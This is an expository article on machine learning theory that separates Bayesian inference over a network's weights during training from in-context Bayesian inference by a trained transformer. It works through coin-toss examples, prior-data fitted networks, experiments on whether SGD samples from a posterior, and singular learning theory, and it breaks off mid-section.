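# Bayesian inference over network weights and Bayesian inference by a trained network: telling the two apart

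## What is being inferred: network weights or the task behind a prompt

Bayesian inference calculates how probable each value of an unknown quantity is, given some evidence. Some researchers argue that training a neural network resembles Bayesian inference about the network's weights (its internal settings), with the training data as the evidence. Others argue that a trained network, whose weights no longer change, makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference about the source of its input. People express both claims as "neural networks are Bayesian", but the claims involve different unknowns and different evidence, and either could be true while the other is false.

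### Bayes' rule

An inference of this kind starts from a *prior*, which gives each possible value of the unknown a probability before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* of a value is the probability of the observed evidence if that value were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, value by value, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The outcome is the *posterior*. For an unknown u and evidence e,

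p(u | e) ∝ p(u) p(e | u),

where the bar reads "given" and ∝ means "proportional to", that is, equal up to the rescaling.

Often the unknown matters only because it helps forecast the next observation. Each value of the unknown implies a forecast, and the Bayesian forecast, called the *posterior predictive*, is the average of these forecasts weighted by the posterior. As Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, the weighting changes with every new observation, and the forecasts converge on those of the true process if that process was among the initial candidates.

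### Weights, training and prompts

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. It can have up to trillions of them, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians. The *training set* is the collection of examples used to set the weights. A *loss* measures how badly the network does on an example. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a confident forecast has a small loss when it is right and a large one when it is wrong. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. After training, the weights stay fixed.

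Most of these networks are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or in simple experiments the results of coin tosses) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The tokens it has read so far are its *context*, or prompt.

A network with fixed weights can still learn from its context, an ability called in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The prompt consists of a sentence calling Albert Einstein German, another calling Mahatma Gandhi Indian, and an unfinished one about Marie Curie. GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt never states that the task is to supply a nationality, so only the examples indicate it. On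 the Bayesian account in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), the inference happens in the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input, and does not change the weights.

### The two formulas

*Inference over weights* treats the weights w as the unknown and a training set D of n items as the evidence:

p(w | D) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)).

Here φ(w) is the weight prior, which encodes how plausible each weight setting is before any data, and L_n(w) is the average loss of the setting w over the training set. With the logarithmic loss, the exponential is a likelihood, because n L_n(w) is a sum of negative log-probabilities, one per training item. Exponentiating −n L_n(w) gives the product of the probabilities that the network with weights w assigns to those items.

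The factor n makes small differences in loss decisive once there is enough data. If one setting of the weights has an average loss 0.01 higher than another, then after 1,000 items its posterior density has fallen by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, relative to the other's. Many papers also multiply n by a number β, which is 1 in the formula above. Levine explains that at β = 0 the data have no influence and the prior remains, while a very large β concentrates the posterior on the best-fitting weights.

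Predicting from a posterior over network weights means averaging the predictions of different networks, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, write this average, the posterior predictive, as an integral over all weight settings. Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a deep network. One approximation they defend is to train the same network several times from different starting points and average their predictions.

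A single run of SGD produces one setting of the weights rather than a distribution over them. The claim that training is Bayesian therefore has to be that SGD reaches different solutions about as often as the weight posterior would suggest. Testing this requires experiments because, as Levine notes, the mathematics of the weight posterior is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD.

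*Inference in context* begins after training, with the weights fixed. The unknown is now the *latent task* θ, the hidden variable that generated one particular sequence, and the evidence is the context c:

p(θ | c) ∝ π(θ) p(c | θ).

The task prior π(θ) gives how common each task is, and p(c | θ) is the probability that task θ would have produced this context. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) studies three kinds of latent task: the proportions of colours in an urn, the coefficients of a linear regression, and the probabilities of moving between states in a Markov chain. In each case, a task drawn from the prior generates a sequence, and the transformer receives only that sequence.

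A network satisfies this claim if its next-token probabilities agree with the posterior predictive over tasks, however it computes them. In the talk abstract *Bayes-filtered transformers*, Wei (2025) even calls such a transformer Bayesian by construction in the idealised limit of training, while granting that it never explicitly represents a posterior.

| | Inference over weights | Inference in context |
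|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the weights w | the latent task θ behind one sequence |
| Evidence | the training set D | the context c |
| Prior | weight prior φ(w) | task prior π(θ) |
| Update | weight settings gain or lose probability according to their loss on D | tasks gain or lose probability according to how well they account for c; the weights stay fixed |
| Prediction | average over many networks, weighted by p(w \| D) | average over tasks, weighted by p(θ \| c), which a single network may output directly |

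### An example with two coins

The simplest case comes from *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026). Each training sequence consists of many tosses of a coin whose *bias*, the chance that it lands heads, is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The bias is chosen again for each sequence. A transformer trains on many of these sequences by predicting the next toss, without ever seeing the biases.

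The trained transformer now receives the context heads, heads, tails. The latent task is the bias of the coin that produced this one sequence, and the task prior is one half for each coin. The 0.8 coin produces this context with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Since the priors are equal, the task posterior for the 0.8 coin is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8. Weighting each coin's probability of heads by its posterior gives a posterior predictive probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 that the next flip is heads.

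Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. After heads, heads, tails, that difference is one and the odds are four to one, the same as after the first toss.

With a different task prior, the same three tosses give a different prediction. Feder and Urbanke trained a separate model on coins whose bias was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Under this prior, the posterior predictive probability of heads is the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two. For heads, heads, tails, that is 3/5, or 0.6. A short context is therefore enough to tell which prior a network's predictions reflect, since 0.68 and 0.6 are easy to distinguish.

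A longer prompt can make it harder to tell which prior a network is using, because different priors can give similar predictions. Aswadi and colleagues use a prompt of 32 tosses with 5 ones and 27 zeros. If ones stand for heads, the predicted probability of heads is 6/34, or about 0.18, under the uniform prior and almost exactly 0.2 under the two-coin prior.

The transformer can learn its task prior, the proportions of the two coins, only from the training sequences. Training on the logarithmic loss makes this possible because it favors predictions that match the posterior predictive. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, describe a prior learned this way as baked into the weights, where it stays unless someone trains the network further.

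The other inference is about which settings of the same transformer's weights are probable, given *all* the training sequences. Its answer cannot be a coin's bias, because the bias changed from one sequence to the next.

Suppose every training sequence is three tosses long and the weight prior gives equal probability to two settings of the weights. Setting A outputs the two-coin predictions (0.68 after heads, heads, tails), and setting B outputs the uniform-prior predictions (0.6). A gives three heads and three tails a probability of 0.26 each, and B gives them 0.25 each, so every such sequence in the training set multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.04. A gives any particular mixed sequence a probability of 0.08, and B gives it one twelfth, so every mixed sequence multiplies the odds by 0.96.

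The two coins produce unmixed sequences 52% of the time. In a training set of 10,000 sequences with exactly that share, the odds on A would reach about 3,000 to 1. (Chance can move that figure a good deal, and longer sequences separate the two settings much faster.)

So heads, heads, tails serves as evidence in two different ways. As a context, it is all the evidence about which coin is in use, and it raises the probability of the 0.8 coin from 0.5 to 0.8. As a training item, it is one of 10,000 sequences and has no bearing on which coin produced any of the others, though it happens to favour B slightly.

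Uncertainty about the weights can also be low while uncertainty about the task is high. Suppose the weight posterior puts almost all its probability on settings that behave like A. A network with any of those settings will still start every new sequence by giving the two coins equal probability, as it should. Even knowing exactly how the network predicts would not tell us its weights, because, as Levine points out, different weight settings can compute the same function.

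### Where the two ideas came from

Bayesian inference over network weights has been studied for longer than Bayesian inference by a trained network. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) credits MacKay (1992) for the practice of sampling a network's parameters from a posterior. Singular learning theory, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) traces to a 2009 work by Watanabe, also began as a theory of Bayesian learning. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) and *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) later examined how far SGD itself behaves like a sampler from the posterior over weights.

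Inference in context grew out of meta-learning, which trains a system on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. In 2019, Ortega and colleagues interpreted meta-learning in Bayesian terms. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues deliberately trained transformers to approximate posterior predictive distributions. The same year, Xie and colleagues used the same idea to explain how language models respond to prompts.

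The terms "prior", "posterior" and "inference" appear in both literatures, and the same symbol can have different meanings. Xie and colleagues use θ for the hidden concept behind a document, while Müller and colleagues use it for the weights of the network. The word "inference" is also ambiguous. In machine learning it commonly means running a trained network, and Müller and colleagues use it this way, as opposed to training. For anyone studying the weight posterior, inference happens during training.

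## How to tell which inference a claim is about

Five questions are enough to classify almost any statement that a neural network "is Bayesian".

1. What is unknown: the network's own weights, or the latent task?
2. What counts as evidence: the training set, or one prompt?
3. Where does the prior come from? A weight prior comes from the architecture and from the distribution that supplies the initial weights. A task prior comes from the mix of tasks in the training data.
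4. When does the update happen? It may happen during training, or during a *forward pass*, which is one run of the finished network from input to output.
5. Where would someone look for the posterior? A weight posterior would show in the spread of solutions across many training runs, or across the late steps of one long run. A task posterior would show in the outputs of a single network, and perhaps in its activations.

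Most statements answer only some of these questions, but the answers constrain one another. If the evidence is a prompt, for instance, the update has to happen in a forward pass. The experiments are also a clue, because testing for a weight posterior requires training the network many times or tracking its weights for a long time, while a test for a task posterior can train the network once and vary the prompt.

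### Claims that name their unknown

Some authors state explicitly which inference they mean. For example, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that if SGD settles into a stable distribution late in training, that distribution is "effectively a tempered version of the Bayesian posterior over the weights". ("Tempered" means that the factor β from the weight-posterior formula need not be 1.) Here the weights are unknown, and training is the update.

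In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) write, "We do not claim a Bayesian posterior over network weights". They claim that a trained transformer outputs the posterior predictive over latent task variables. In one of their tasks, each sequence reveals, pair by pair, a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, and the exact Bayesian prediction for a new input gives each of them a probability of 1/8. Each sequence has a new matching, so the evidence about it can come only from the prompt.

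For a regression task, Agarwal and colleagues describe a "posterior over linear weights", meaning the three coefficients that generated one sequence. A hurried reader could mistake these for the transformer's own weights. To classify a claim about a posterior over weights, the reader therefore needs to know which weights it refers to.

### Statements that take more reading

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) discuss both inferences in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They trained a transformer on sequences that interleave pieces of several time series, each following its own fixed rule and marked with its own label. Some series break off and resume later. One of their hypotheses, "observation-based Bayesian recall", is that the network ignores the label, infers from the newest observation which earlier series has resumed, and predicts accordingly. The unknown in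 this inference is which series has resumed, and the evidence is in the context.

Their test fits that reading, because it altered the prompt. When they put the wrong label in front of a resumed series, the network's prediction of the first item went wrong, but its predictions of later items hardly changed. (Other prompts showed that these later predictions were not optimal in the Bayesian sense.)

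An appendix to the same paper reviews earlier work under the heading "Are deep neural networks Bayesian predictors?" It begins with inference in context, including the account by Xie and colleagues. It then reports a conjecture by Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal that larger transformers do Bayesian inference because their layers can imitate more steps of gradient descent. This imitation would happen inside a forward pass, using the prompt's examples as data, and would not change the weights.

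In the next paragraph, Daniels and colleagues write that gradient descent can approximate a Bayes-optimal predictor, and they cite the 2017 and 2020 papers that treat SGD as a posterior sampler. "Gradient descent" now refers to the procedure that trains the network. They then discuss singular learning theory and sudden changes during training.

None of this is a mistake, since the paper never uses a result about one inference to support a claim about the other. But a reader who takes the heading as a single question would count two bodies of evidence towards one answer. Citations are no more reliable as a guide to which inference a claim is about. For the phrase "Bayesian prediction" in its in-context hypothesis, the paper cites Xie and colleagues and Müller and colleagues (2021), but also MacKay's 1992 work on the weight posterior.

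In the forum discussion *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, one commenter makes a claim about inference over network weights. Arguing from singular learning theory, the commenter writes that neural networks work because "SGD weights solutions by their parameter volume" ("weights" is a verb here), with a result "close enough to a bayesian posterior" to be modelled as one. The solutions are settings of the network's weights, and SGD selects among them during training.

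A sceptic in the thread replied that a learning method can favour some solutions over others without having a prior, and asked what the prior was supposed to be. The commenter answered that it was uniform over all weights. That answer is incomplete without bounds on the weights, because no probability distribution is uniform over an unlimited range. Another comment lists choices that come before any weight prior, including the architecture, width and depth.

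Asking for the prior also changed the course of the argument. The commenter had relied on a paper comparing SGD with a posterior. The sceptic pointed out that this posterior belonged to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, and that the Gaussian process predicts worse than the trained network. The commenter conceded that resemblance to that posterior therefore could not explain why the network does well.

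In another forum comment, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, gave inference in context its own name, "virtual Bayesianism". On this hypothesis, a transformer processes the examples in its context so that its activations represent "something like a Bayesian posterior for some 'inner' model", and then predicts from that posterior. He called the evidence preliminary and did not ask readers to believe that the transformers of the time did this.

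Murfet's hypothesis is stronger than the one Agarwal and colleagues state in their clarification, because a researcher would have to find both matching outputs and the posterior in the activations to confirm it.

*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (Müller, Hollmann and Hutter, 2024) has the most misleading wording, because it sounds like a claim about weights. It proposes to see networks as "an approximation of the true posterior, as defined by the data-generating process", and contrasts this with the traditional view of training as a search for the parameters that best fit a dataset. It also has a section titled "Neural Network Training as Posterior Approximation".

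In their equations, however, the weights appear only as a single setting that minimises the loss. The posterior is the distribution of the output given the input. When the input is a prompt, this posterior becomes an average over latent functions, in which each function counts in proportion to its probability given a set written as D_train. D_train stands for the examples in the prompt, although the name suggests the transformer's training set. Training gives the network the ability to approximate this posterior, and the network updates on particular evidence later, in the forward pass.

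In one experiment, a transformer trained only on step functions, which jump from one level to another at some point, still predicted smooth curves. Many different step functions could have produced the examples in its context, and the average of many such functions is smooth.

Müller, Hollmann and Hutter trained 100 small networks, differing only in their random seeds, to tell the input 0 from the input 1. All of them predicted well at 0 and 1, but their predictions differed for inputs in between. The training data contained no such inputs, so the posterior defined by the data-generating process does not exist there. This posterior therefore can't be used to infer which of the possible networks a training run will produce, which is a question about weights.

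The table sets out the answers, with the review by Daniels and colleagues split in two.

| Statement | Unknown | Evidence | Prior | Update | Where to look for the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels and colleagues, on in-context learning | latent task | the prompt | mix of tasks in the training data | forward pass | predictions |
| Daniels and colleagues, on SGD | weights, or the function they compute | training set | distribution over weights before training | training | solutions SGD reaches |
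| Commenter in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* | weights | training set | uniform over weights | training | solutions SGD reaches |
| Murfet | an "inner" model | the prompt | not stated | forward pass | activations and predictions |
| Müller, Hollmann and Hutter | latent function | the prompt | process that generates the training data | forward pass | predictions |

### A prior over another network's weights

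The two inferences are hardest to tell apart when the latent task is itself a set of network weights. This case arises with *prior-data fitted networks*, the transformers that Müller and colleagues introduced in 2021.

To build a prior-data fitted network, researchers choose a prior over tasks and write a program that samples datasets from it. They draw a dataset, hide some of its labels, and train a transformer to predict the hidden labels from the rest of the dataset, then repeat this with new datasets. After training, a user supplies a real dataset and a new input, and one forward pass returns a probability distribution for the missing label. The method only requires that a program can sample from the prior, and it never explicitly computes the posterior over tasks.

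In one experiment, the prior was over the weights of a second, much smaller network. For each dataset, Müller and colleagues drew random weights for the small network, fed it random inputs and recorded its outputs. The transformer received the inputs and outputs but never the small network's weights. Averaging over those weights gives the prediction that the transformer should approximate:

p(y | x, c) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | c) dθ.

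Here c is the dataset in the context, x is the new input, y is its label, and θ is the small network's weights.

The experiment used two sizes of small network, one with 3 input features and 5 hidden units per layer, and one with 8 features and 64 hidden units. Müller and colleagues sampled 100 new datasets for the evaluation, each with 100 labelled examples and 200 test points. They compared the transformer with two standard methods that work directly on the small network's weights. NUTS, a Monte Carlo sampler, draws many weight settings and averages their predictions. Bayes-by-Backprop fits a simple distribution to the weight posterior, draws weight settings from it, and averages their predictions.

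The transformer reached the same performance about 1,000 times faster than Bayes-by-Backprop and 10,000 times faster than NUTS. The running times compared are per dataset and exclude training the transformer, which took up to a few days on one GPU for the models in the paper. NUTS ran on a CPU rather than a GPU because it was faster there.

Müller and colleagues scored every method by its logarithmic loss on datasets drawn from the prior. They prove that this loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the method's predictions and the exact posterior predictive, plus a constant. The scores can therefore rank the methods, but they do not show how close any of them came to the exact posterior predictive, which nobody can compute for these networks. It can be computed for a Gaussian process with known settings, and there the transformer's predictions were nearly identical to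 it.

This is inference in context on all five questions. The unknown is the small network's weights, which change with every dataset, and the evidence is the 100 labelled examples in the prompt. The prior is the distribution from which the researchers drew the small network's weights. The update happens in a forward pass, and the result appears in the output of one transformer whose own weights are fixed.

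The transformer's weights also have a posterior, given all the datasets it saw in training, but this experiment provides no evidence about it. The proof that the transformer approximates the right predictions requires only that training found weights with the lowest possible loss. Any other way of finding weights that produce the same outputs would have given the same scores.

The two priors are also separate. If the researchers edited the sampling program to double the typical size of the small network's weights, the transformer would still start from the same random initial weights. But after training on the new datasets, it would make different predictions from the same prompt.

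For the small network, the same calculation is ordinary inference over weights. The 100 examples are the small network's training set and NUTS samples from the posterior over its weights, whereas the transformer receives those examples as a prompt. "Bayesian inference over neural network weights" describes both cases, so the phrase is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which network makes the prediction and which network's weights are unknown.

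*In-Context Parametric Inference* (2025) studies networks that read a dataset and output the parameters of another model, such as a linear model or a shallow neural network. Some output a single best estimate and others a full posterior. A network that outputs a distribution over weights is still doing inference in context, because those weights belong to the other model. The single estimates generally did better than the full posteriors, although the posteriors were competitive on some problems with few parameters.

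### From small networks to real tables

Müller and colleagues also widened the prior so that the small network's architecture varied along with its weights, and tested the resulting transformer on about 20 real tables with 30 labelled rows at a time. It had the best average rank, ahead of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Its predicted probabilities were also the most reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.025 against 0.066 for XGBoost.

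No small network had generated those tables, so the posterior was over the weights of an assumed network. The result shows that this assumption was useful for prediction. The researchers had also tuned the task prior on six other datasets, so it came partly from real data and partly from their own choices.

TabPFN, a family of prior-data fitted networks for tables, grew out of this work. According to *State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), its training data came from random neural networks of this kind and from simple structural causal models, systems of equations that compute each variable from its causes. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of synthetic datasets at about 130 million.

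The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 features. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), released in September, accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 features, and its developers changed the synthetic prior to suit wider tables and grouped data. A model from this release ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark for predictions from tables. On another benchmark, BeyondArena, carefully tuned ensembles of ordinary networks still do better on very large tables and on data whose test cases come from later dates or unseen groups. TabPFN models and tools built on them have uses including forecasting, survival analysis and causal inference.

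The terms used to describe these models can hide which inference is taking place. Prior Labs calls the user's labelled rows the "training set" and reports a "fit time" for them. In the standard model, those rows are the context. The network processes them once, stores the intermediate results and then predicts new rows in well under a second, all without changing its weights. A high benchmark rank shows that its predictions are accurate on real tables, but not how closely they match the exact posterior predictive under the synthetic prior.

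## Testing whether training samples weights from a posterior

If training draws weights from a posterior, many independent training runs should reach each solution about as often as the posterior predicts. Two runs almost never end at the same weights, even when the networks compute the same function, so researchers compare functions rather than weights.

Here, a network's "function" is the list of labels it gives to a fixed set of test inputs, so two networks that agree on all of those inputs have the same function. With 100 test images and two possible labels, there are 2^100 possible functions, about 10^30.

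The test needs two numbers for each function f. P_SGD(f | S) is the share of training runs that end at f, when every run uses the same training set S but starts from fresh random weights. P_B(f | S) is the probability of f under the weight posterior, added up over all the weight settings that compute f. In the simplest version, the likelihood is one for a network that labels every training example correctly and zero for any other network. Then, for every f that fits the training set,

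P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, and P(S) is the probability that such a network fits S at all. In principle, a researcher could estimate P_B by drawing random weights, discarding every network that makes a mistake on the training set, and counting how often f turns up among the rest.

P(S) is the same for every function that fits, so one such function can be more probable than another only because random weights produce it more often. If P_SGD and P_B agree, the architecture and the distribution of initial weights mostly determine which solution training finds, and SGD adds little bias of its own.

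### Counting functions over a million training runs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported an early comparison of this kind. On an artificial task with true-or-false inputs and outputs, two variants of SGD found individual functions about as often as random sampling did. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, then ran the test on images and text.

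To estimate P_SGD, they drew initial weights from a truncated Gaussian and trained the network until the first epoch at which it classified every training example correctly. They then recorded its labels on the test inputs. They repeated this with new initial weights between 10,000 and a million times for each experiment.

Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate P_B. Discarding random networks that did not fit the training images would not have worked with 10,000 images, because practically no random network fits them all. As the layers of a network with random weights become wider, the distribution of its outputs approaches a Gaussian process. For training with squared error, the posterior has an exact formula, so they could draw samples from it and turn each output into a label by its sign. For the logarithmic loss they needed a further approximation, which made those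 estimates of P_B less accurate.

The experiments covered four datasets, each with two classes: handwritten digits (MNIST, divided into even and odd), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), film reviews, and radar measurements of the ionosphere. The architectures were fully connected networks, convolutional networks for images, and an LSTM, which reads text word by word. The test sets had only 50 or 100 inputs because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed.

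The clearest result comes from a fully connected network on MNIST, with a million SGD runs and a million samples from the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For functions this common, P_SGD and P_B typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the training set has a probability of about 10^−30. Average test error was also similar, at 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

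The match was also good for the other datasets and architectures, though less close where estimating P_B required the extra approximation. It became much closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

A factor of ten is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it is large enough that SGD can matter in practice. Mingard and colleagues call these remaining differences "second order". With the logarithmic loss and Adam, a popular variant of SGD, average test error on MNIST rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512. Making the learning rate four times larger at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. P_B does not depend on the batch size or the learning rate, so these changes came from the optimiser. With squared error, larger batches gave better results instead.

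The two methods no longer matched when 20% of the training images had random labels. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The trained networks also had a higher test error, 13.4% compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

They explain both results informally. A function's volume is the share of random weight settings that compute it, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, functions with huge volumes will probably have large basins, whatever the details of the optimiser. Random labels make the volumes less unequal, so the optimiser's details matter more.

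This explanation does not require SGD to be a sampler. Mingard and colleagues compare it to the finding that the RNA shapes random sequences produce most often are also the ones an evolving population tends to find first. Most of their runs stopped once training error reached zero, so the experiments mainly concern which solution SGD reaches first, and much less where it would spend its time if training continued.

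### Random guessing against gradient descent

Later work mostly frames the question in terms of volume. According to the *volume hypothesis*, solutions that perform well on new data take up far more of weight space than other solutions with low training loss, so SGD is more likely to find them. Guess & Check tests this directly by drawing random weights until a network fits the training data, then comparing its test accuracy with that of a network trained by SGD. This method samples from P_B directly rather than through a Gaussian process. It is practical only for small training sets, because each added example rules out more of the random networks.

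Comparing accuracies is a weaker test than comparing functions, since two methods could be equally accurate and still find different functions. But if the accuracies differ, SGD cannot be drawing from the same distribution. In the experiments of *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), making networks deeper reduced accuracy similarly for both methods, which suggests the architecture was the cause. Making them wider did not reduce the accuracy of the random networks, but it significantly improved the accuracy of SGD, because SGD found solutions that separated the classes by a larger margin.

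*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for matrix factorisation, a simple model that theorists often use in place of a full network. It shows that Guess & Check generalises worse as the model gets wider, and that gradient descent generalises better than Guess & Check.

The size of the training set may explain why other experiments had favoured the volume hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the conflicting results came from training sets of different sizes, and examined the sizes in between. For networks with binary weights, they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training over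 random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This agrees with the tighter match that Mingard and colleagues saw with more data.

For language models, the volumes are too small for anyone to count solutions this way. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that randomly drawn weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model.

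Scherlis and Belrose also consider the strongest form of the claim, "Neural net training samples from the Bayesian posterior", likely false for real networks. Within a low-loss region that curves more steeply in some directions than in others, common optimisers do not spread out as the posterior does. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which the posterior gives roughly the right odds of training ending in one region rather than another, but not the distribution inside each region. In support, they found that networks which overfit sit in smaller regions than networks which generalise well. This is evidence about the prior, but it does not show how often SGD reaches each region.

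### Loss, complexity and the free energy

Singular learning theory gives a formula for how much posterior probability a region of weight space holds. Let u be the setting with the lowest loss in the region. The *free energy* of the region is the negative logarithm of its share of the posterior before rescaling, so a lower free energy means a higher probability:

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw ≈ n L_n(u) + λ(u) log n,

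where the integral runs over the region, and the approximation leaves out smaller terms. The first term measures how badly u fits the n training examples. The second is a penalty for complexity, and λ(u) is the *local learning coefficient*, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced as a complexity measure for deep networks.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weights near u shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at u. For small ε, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ.

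Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss near the solution is a² + b². The good weights form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just a², b does not affect it. The good weights then form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. When every direction away from u raises the loss quadratically, λ is half the number of weights. Flatter solutions have a lower λ.

The log n appears because, with n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the minimum. The volume of these weights is about n^−λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

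Since one term grows with n and the other with log n, the more probable solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its λ is higher by 3. With 100 examples, B gains 1 from its better fit and loses about 14 to its complexity, so A is far more probable under the posterior. With 10,000 examples, B gains 100 and loses about 28. B becomes more probable than A at about 2,300 examples.

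For most networks nobody can calculate λ exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling near the trained solution. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps like SGD but adds random noise of a chosen strength, so that in the long run it visits weights about as often as a posterior would. A pull towards u keeps the sampler nearby. If u is a true local minimum, the samples have a higher average loss than u itself, and the estimate is

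λ̂ = n × (average loss of the samples − L_n(u)) / log n,

with β in the weight posterior set to 1/log n. Few directions in which the weights can move freely mean a larger rise in loss, and so a larger λ̂.

The researchers set up the "posterior" in this procedure around u. They choose the noise, the pull and the value of β, and they could run the same procedure on weights that someone had written in by hand. λ̂ measures the shape of the loss around the point where training ended, whatever process led there, so a sensible λ̂ for a trained network is no evidence that SGD drew the network from a posterior.

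### Transitions in the posterior and in training

The free energy can still help test the claim about SGD, because it predicts which solutions have the most posterior probability at each sample size. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compared those predictions with training in a network small enough to analyse fully. The network compresses six input features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. Its weights assign each feature an arrow in the plane, and at the solutions the paper analysed, the tips of the longest arrows form a regular polygon. The network represents five of the six features when the polygon is a pentagon and all six when it is a hexagon.

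A *Bayesian transition* happens when the solution with the most posterior probability changes as the number of training examples, n, grows. In a *dynamical transition*, n stays fixed, and a single training run leaves one solution and settles near another as the number of training steps grows.

Chen and colleagues worked out λ and the loss for each polygon mathematically, without training anything.

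| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The free-energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. In posterior samples drawn with NUTS, using ten datasets for each sample size, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, a sample size at which the posterior puts more probability on the hexagon than on the pentagon. The loss went through long plateaus separated by sudden drops, and each plateau matched one of the known solutions. λ̂ rose with each drop in loss. Training thus moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the posterior does when n grows.

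But no run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. Some went from the pentagon to a pentagon with a positive bias, which has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss. Based on the two main terms of the free energy, the posterior should put more probability on the hexagon than on that solution at every sample size.

Chen and colleagues write that the two kinds of transition need not be related. Posterior probability can shift between distant regions, whereas SGD has to travel through the weights in between, and a barrier of high loss may block it. They propose a one-way connection called the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. It holds that whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true, SGD can end up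 in a region with low posterior probability.

### Why SGD's noise is not a sampler's noise

The theoretical argument for treating SGD as a sampler starts from its resemblance to SGLD. Each random batch gives a slightly different gradient, and this variation acts like the noise that SGLD adds deliberately. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the assumptions under which SGD would settle into a tempered posterior. The steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the training set, and the noise must change only slowly as the weights change. The temperature, 1/β, then rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size.

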